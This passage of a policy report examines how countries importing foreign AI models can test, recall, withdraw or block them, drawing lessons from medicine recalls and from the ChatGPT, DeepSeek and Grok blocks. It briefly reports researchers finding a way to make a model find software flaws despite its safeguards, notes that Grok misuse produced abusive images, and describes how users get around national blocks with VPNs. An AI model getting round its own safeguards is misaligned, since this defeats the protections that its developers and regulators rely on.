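However, a foreign assessment helps only if it covers the same product and use. The Gambia had imported syrups that the manufacturer could not sell at home, and Bastani and colleagues warn that medicines for export may face weaker rules than those for domestic use. A developer could have thorough test results for its model in English but none for prescriptions in Swahili. The model version or filters used in Kenya might also differ from those the foreign regulator examined. Kenya should therefore ask what the regulator tested and arrange to be told if it changes its assessment.

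Thalidomide shows the risk of relying on other regulators' approvals. Dozens of countries allowed its sale, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American FDA, kept asking for better evidence and the agency did not approve it. The United States avoided most of the birth defects that the drug caused elsewhere.

### The case for national and regional capacity

The Gambia's experience is a good argument for having experts at home. Local doctors noticed the outbreak, and the Gambian parliament concluded that the lack of a laboratory had delayed the test results, according to The Voice's *Parliament releases report on AKI that killed 70 children*. In June 2026, nearly four years after the deaths, the country opened a national laboratory for food and drugs, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). A law had authorised such a laboratory years before the outbreak.

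A laboratory alone would not have been enough. The syrups entered the country because nobody enforced the registration rule, and the task force largely blamed negligence at the Medicines Control Agency, The Point reports. A list of approved products and an official who checks it cost far less than a laboratory. The AI equivalent would be the register of models described earlier, kept up to date by someone with the power to ask questions.

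Testing a hosted AI model is also much cheaper than testing a drug. A few staff can ask it a question 200 times over the internet for a few dollars. The work mostly requires people who understand both the language and the subject, and for Swahili medical advice those people are in East Africa. They could also watch local news and social media for rumours of harm, much as Bastani and colleagues recommend for disease outbreaks. They would still need foreign regulators to examine the weights or training data of a closed model.

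Countries could share the cost through a regional institute. If an African Union institute cost $3 million a year and all 55 member states paid equally, each would pay about $55,000. The institute could combine reports that are too few to show a pattern in any one country, and it would be harder for a developer to ignore than a single small government. West Africa already has a network of reference laboratories, which held its sixth annual meeting in The Gambia in 2026, according to The Point's *Gambia hosts West Africa's top lab experts to fortify regional health defence*.

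The main objection is that continental institutions take years to build. The African Union adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, and the agency got its first director general only in 2025. A regional institute would also depend on national officials to collect reports and act on its findings. If a country had nobody to do this, the institute might never hear about patients there.

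The Gambian task force recommended building a national laboratory and, in the meantime, asking UN agencies and foreign regulators for help with testing. A country could likewise start its work on AI with two or three officials who receive reports, run simple tests and know whom to contact abroad. It could use foreign assessments for everything else. Neighbours that share a language could then pool their testers without waiting for the whole continent to do so. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could begin by testing models on the dosing questions that Swahili speakers ask most often.

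## Recall, withdrawal and blocking of a foreign model

If a developer ignores a report about a dangerous fault, officials in the importing country may decide to stop people from using the model. They could collect a contaminated syrup from the importer's warehouse, but a hosted model runs on a server abroad. Without foreign help, they can usually only block their own residents' access to it.

### What each measure does to a model

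*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines recall and withdrawal. A recall is any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. A withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

The Act does not define three other measures. A suspension is a temporary stop, usually until the company meets certain conditions. A rollback replaces the current version of a model with an earlier one. Blocking cuts off access from within a country while the model continues to run everywhere else.

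| Measure | Model hosted abroad | Model inside a local product | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The host switches the model off for existing users | The local firm disables the feature | Every operator deletes its copy |
| Withdrawal | The host accepts no new users | The firm stops selling the product | The developer and other sites remove the download |
| Suspension | The host switches the model off for a time | The firm disables the feature for a time | Every operator pauses its copy |
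| Rollback | The host restores an earlier version | The firm asks its host for an earlier version | Every operator installs an earlier version |
| Blocking | Network operators or app stores cut off access | Officials can simply order the firm to stop | Network operators block download sites, but existing copies still work |

For a hosted model, recall and withdrawal can amount to the same thing. When a pharmacy stops selling a medicine, people who already bought it still have it. A chatbot user has no copy of the model and relies on the host for each answer, so a host that stops supplying the model also takes it out of use.

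Officials can order a local firm to switch off a feature or change suppliers, but neither they nor the firm can make a foreign host bring back an old version. A rollback also restores any faults fixed in the newer version.

### How countries recall imported medicines

A medicines regulator usually starts a recall with the company that holds the licence or, if that company is abroad, with the importer. The importer's sales records show which wholesalers, hospitals and pharmacies received the batch. They set aside their remaining stock and return it, and the importer compares the number of packs it got back with the number it sold. If the danger is serious, the recall extends to patients' homes, as it did in The Gambia.

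The regulator can also suspend the product's licence, which makes further sales illegal, and have customs officers refuse new shipments. The American FDA relies heavily on border controls because it can request, but not order, recalls of most drugs. When it places a foreign factory on an import alert, its officers can detain that factory's products without examining them. The importer then has to show that the goods meet American rules, so the FDA does not have to prove that each shipment breaks them.

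All these powers apply to people and goods inside the country. A regulator can give similar orders to a clinic or bank that builds a foreign model into its service. For a chatbot that people open directly, the closest equivalent to a customs post is a network operator or an app store.

Recalls can fail to reach importing countries even when the manufacturer announces them worldwide. In November 2018 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists and its media partners published the *Implant Files*, an investigation of medical devices in 36 countries. They found that doctors in some countries were still implanting devices that companies had pulled from sale in others. No public body had collected the world's recall notices in one place, so the journalists built a database, starting with more than 70,000 notices from eleven countries.

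The database cannot show how often recalls fail to reach countries where the device was sold. If it has no notice from a country about a faulty pacemaker, the manufacturer may not have announced the recall there, but it may also never have sold the pacemaker there, or the regulator may not publish its notices.

A hip implant sold by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, shows the problem more clearly. DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in December 2009 and announced a worldwide recall in August 2010, but India's regulator did not issue a public alert until December 2013. An Indian government committee later found that about 4,700 people in India had received the implant and that the company could not trace more than 3,600 of them. Most of the patients therefore missed check-ups that might have caught the damage early.

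A host can switch off a model for all its users at once, but a warning may not reach them all. For example, if a developer emails its American customers that a model confuses weekly and daily doses, a clinic in Kenya that buys access through a reseller may never see the message. A warning may also miss people using local products built on old copies of open weights, because the developer doesn't know who has those copies.

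### When there is no substitute

Removing a bad product can hurt people who depend on it. In late 2022, FDA inspectors found serious failures at an Indian factory owned by Intas Pharmaceuticals, which supplied about half of the cisplatin, a cheap and widely used cancer drug, in the United States. Intas stopped production. In May 2023, a network of American cancer centres surveyed 27 of its members, and 70% of those that replied were short of cisplatin. The FDA allowed imports of a Chinese version that it had never approved.

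ProPublica reported in 2025 that since 2013 the FDA had let foreign factories under its import bans keep sending more than 150 drugs or ingredients to the United States, mostly to prevent shortages. If the world's richest drug market can't always enforce a ban without risking shortages, a smaller country that depends on one foreign supplier will find it even harder.

The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose clinics use a chatbot to translate 10,000 prescriptions a month, and it gets the dose wrong in 0.1% of them, or ten. If officials block it, half the patients get no translation, and 1% of those misread the label. The block would prevent ten mistakes and cause 50. If the clinics could find interpreters for all but 500 patients, the block would cause only five mistakes, and officials would be right to impose it. In this example, the model's error rate matters less than whether the clinics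 have interpreters.

### The EU's power to recall a model

The strongest legal power over a foreign model belongs to the European Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "where necessary and appropriate" request a developer of a general-purpose model to do three things:

- comply with its basic obligations, such as documentation and appointing a representative;
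- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of these measures. Before requesting any of them, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make its promises binding and close the matter. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to the ceiling described earlier. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers took effect on 2 August.

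On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models." According to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), the Commission had not previously raised this power publicly in connection with particular incidents. Its publicly known actions have been more modest. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December there was no public sign that it had restricted a model.

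An importing country outside the EU would benefit from such an order only if the developer changed or withdrew the model everywhere. The developer might instead block only European users, which would not help Kenya. A fault that appears only in Swahili is also unlikely to raise concern about systemic risk in Europe.

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly lets the authorities request a suspension, a recall or a new evaluation after a serious incident. The law covers foreign companies active in Vietnam, but its list of terms does not define recall, so a host could argue about whether it had to switch the model off for Vietnamese users or for everyone.

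Most other importing countries could not issue such an order even if they found the fault themselves. Many are setting up bodies to test AI models, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies in their sample has the power to act on its findings. Such a body would have to persuade a regulator to order local firms to stop using the model.

### Blocks and suspensions so far

Governments that have cut off a foreign chatbot, or tried to, have mostly used laws written for other purposes.

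| Case | Legal basis | What people lost | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Data protection law | The whole service | About 4 weeks |
| Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Data protection law | New downloads of the app | About 10 weeks |
| Germany, DeepSeek, 2025 | EU rules on illegal content and data protection | Nothing by order of the stores | Not applicable |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Rules for private online services | The chatbot | About 3 weeks |
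| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Communications law | The chatbot | 12 days |

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Malaysia blocked it the next day. They were the first countries to block Grok, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026).

Malaysia first tried to get the fault fixed before it restricted access. Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* lists notices on 3 and 8 January that demanded technical safeguards and better moderation. X replied on 7 and 9 January, but mostly described how users could report images, which does little for victims who have never seen them. The regulator called the replies insufficient because they ignored the risks in the tool's design, according to the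 Malaysian news agency Bernama.

X met Malaysian officials on 21 January, and Malaysia lifted its block two days later. Malaysia relied on "clarifications and initial confirmations" from the company, according to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform*. Indonesia restored access on 1 February after X committed in writing to improve the service and prevent misuse. RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) adds that Indonesia reserved the right to suspend Grok again.

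It is hard to say how much of this the blocks achieved. X announced new safeguards by 15 January, within days of the blocks, but Britain's online safety regulator had already opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026), and other governments were also pressing the company. In late January, after X had announced the safeguards, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested Grok, and it produced sexualised images in response to 29 of 43 requests. Neither Malaysia nor Indonesia published a test of its own before restoring access, though a few officials could have run one in an afternoon.

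In *Grok*, a commentary for a Singapore research institute, Trajano (2026) argues that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines (which announced its ban on 15 January) could block the Grok chatbot quickly because they already had the legal and technical means to block pornography and gambling sites. Blocking is harder for countries without such systems. These systems are also a reason for caution, because a government that can block a chatbot in a day for making abusive images can block one just as quickly for criticising a minister.

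Korea took a gentler approach to DeepSeek. Its privacy regulator recommended a pause, DeepSeek agreed, and the app became unavailable in Korean app stores on 15 February 2025. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website remained open to everyone. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The regulator then found that the company had sent users' data abroad without consent, and that a company linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, had received the text of users' questions. DeepSeek stopped sending the questions in April, published a privacy policy in Korean and returned to the stores on 28 April.

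The regulator got DeepSeek to correct the fault without blocking the whole service. It helped that the fault was easy to define and fix, since DeepSeek only had to stop sending certain data to another company. If the model had been giving dangerous medical advice, halting new downloads would have left every existing user exposed for ten weeks.

Berlin's data protection commissioner had less success. In May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to remove its app from German stores, stop transferring data to China or meet the legal conditions for doing so. The company did none of these, and on 27 June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The stores had to consider her notice promptly but could decide for themselves whether to act, and neither publicly announced a removal in the following weeks. A notice to an intermediary is therefore useful mainly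 when the intermediary agrees or when officials can follow it with a binding order. The Italian authority had addressed an order to DeepSeek itself.

Governments have the most control over their own use of a foreign model. On 4 February 2025 Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products from government systems and prevent anyone from installing them again. Several Korean ministries blocked the chatbot on their computers the same week. Neither government needed DeepSeek's cooperation. A health ministry could tell public hospitals to stop using a model for prescriptions while still allowing it for appointment letters. The order would protect nobody outside public hospitals, but it would be fast, narrow and easy to reverse. Hospitals could lower its cost by including in their contracts a right to suspend the service without penalty.

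### How people get around a block

A network operator usually blocks a website by refusing to look up its address. A user can evade this by choosing another address service or using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes the user appear to be in another country. After Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot's account on X continued to reply to people there, and one reply described the block as easy to bypass with a VPN.

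On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to users in Italy. It reopened the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check for new users and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing the GitHub output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Google searches for ways around blocks rose in Italy, as did use of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that people had quickly found ways to keep using ChatGPT.

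Later work by the same researchers, using data on more than 36,000 programmers, found that less experienced people briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced people became less productive at routine tasks. The first estimate of a 50% fall should therefore not be used as a general measure of the damage from blocking a model. The evidence of evasion is more direct, but searches and Tor traffic don't show what share of ordinary users got around the ban.

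*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) found similar evidence over a longer period by searching scientific papers for words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". It estimated that authors had used ChatGPT in about one in eight preprints by August 2023. Use was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer the service, including China and Russia, than where it did. Many authors in the countries without the service had an unusually strong reason to get around the restriction, because they had to write in a foreign language.

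Programmers and scientists are probably much better at evading a block than patients with cheap phones. A block that a fifth of users evade would still protect the rest. But some who evade it may use the relays described earlier, which can supply a worse model under the same name. Officials would also find it harder to learn about harms, since few people will report an injury from a service they were not supposed to use.

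Blocking can miss even people who make no effort to evade it. If a Kenyan clinic's software runs on a server in Ireland and sends its questions to the model from there, blocking the chatbot's website in Kenya won't stop the clinic from using the model. Officials need the register of models to find such products and order each deployer to stop using the model.

### Weights that nobody can call back

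Authorities have little hope of recalling a model once people have downloaded its weights. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. They recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards. The company Runway removed its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but users who had saved the file put it back online.

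Recovering most copies of a model would achieve very little. The Gambia's medicine recall made children safer with each bottle it collected, because the remaining bottles could not be copied. If officials deleted 84% of the copies of a model, anyone with a remaining copy could replace the deleted ones the same day. Model files also don't expire as medicines do, so a copy that officials missed would still work ten years later.

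Restricting an app does little to limit the use of a model's weights, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it, and within about ten days Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their clouds. Italy's order against DeepSeek's app could stop the company from collecting Italians' data, but it could not protect them from any faulty medical advice the model gave, because an Italian firm could still run R1 itself or rent it from an American host.

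Authorities can still reduce the danger by asking the main download sites to remove the model or display a warning, ordering local hosts and deployers to stop using it, and publishing a fingerprint of the file so that firms can check whether they have it. These steps protect people who use the model in good faith, but they won't stop a criminal who wants the dangerous version from keeping it.

### The June 2026 export controls

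Importing countries can also lose access to a model they want to keep. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected organisations that look for security flaws. The Korean organisations included the Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung, according to *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026), an article in The Korea Times.

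The American order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, early Saturday morning in Seoul. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the order covered foreigners everywhere, including its own foreign staff. It objected that a narrow way of bypassing a safeguard did not justify "recalling a commercial model" used by hundreds of millions of people. The company disabled both models for everyone, so the order had the effect of a worldwide recall.

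The Korean science ministry first said it was checking the facts. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum* reported that the controls had disrupted the country's use of AI against cyber threats. Nobody appears to have documented a successful attack resulting from the disruption. The OECD's monitor, in *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration*, classed the event as a hazard because it found no reports of direct harm. The Korean organisations had only had the model for a few days, and Anthropic's older models still worked. The loss would probably have been much worse after a year, once staff had built their routines around the model.

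Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. A group of American organisations got access to Mythos 5 first. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still working with the government to extend access to other domestic and foreign partners.

A company can protect itself by having a second supplier, provided that the same government can't restrict both. During the same weeks, Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). A Korean company that had planned to switch from Anthropic to OpenAI might therefore have lost access to both. Korea is also funding its own models, though Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor quoted by The Korea Times, expects replacing the leading foreign ones to be extremely difficult.

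An open-weight model on a domestic server is a better reserve, since no foreign government can switch it off. It may be less capable, and the country could not recall it if it proved dangerous. A hospital or bank should test its reserve model before it is needed, on its own tasks and in its own language, because a hurried change of models could replace a known fault with an unknown one.

### When a small market can get a fault fixed

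The June controls also show how quickly a developer can change a hosted model. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Within three weeks of the order, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic made the change even though it considered the fault minor and had found that weaker models could do the same things. The US government could keep the model offline until it was satisfied, but Kenya has no such power over an American company.

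A small country has the best chance of getting a foreign model fixed or withdrawn when people in larger markets have the same problem. OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update worldwide within days because users everywhere were complaining. Malaysia and Indonesia pressed X at the same time as Britain and others. A government that finds a fault in its own language should therefore check whether it also appears in English or Spanish, and send any examples it finds in those languages to the developer and to larger regulators.

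Whether a small country benefits from a fix made for a larger market also depends on the kind of fix. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether strict rules in one market improve products elsewhere. One view is that a developer can cheaply give Europeans full documentation and everyone else very little, because the model stays the same. The opposing view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, so making separate versions would cost too much. If each view is right about the measures it describes, a small country can expect to benefit from a model retrained to meet EU rules, but it may have to ask separately for a warning label, a local-language filter or a phone number for complaints.

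Faults that appear only in one small language are the hardest to get fixed. The developer earns little from that market, few of its staff can read the wrong answers, and larger regulators have no reason to care. Officials can reduce the developer's work by supplying the exact questions, the correct answers and a count of the model's errors. Neighbouring countries that test models together could send one list for all speakers of the language. A paying customer, such as a bank or a mobile phone company, may get a faster reply than a ministry, particularly if its contract is about to expire.

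If the developer still does nothing, a local firm can often work around the fault. The clinic with the methotrexate problem could set its software to send every question about doses to a nurse and let the chatbot answer the rest. This would not protect people who use the foreign chatbot directly, so the health ministry would have to warn them not to rely on it for doses.
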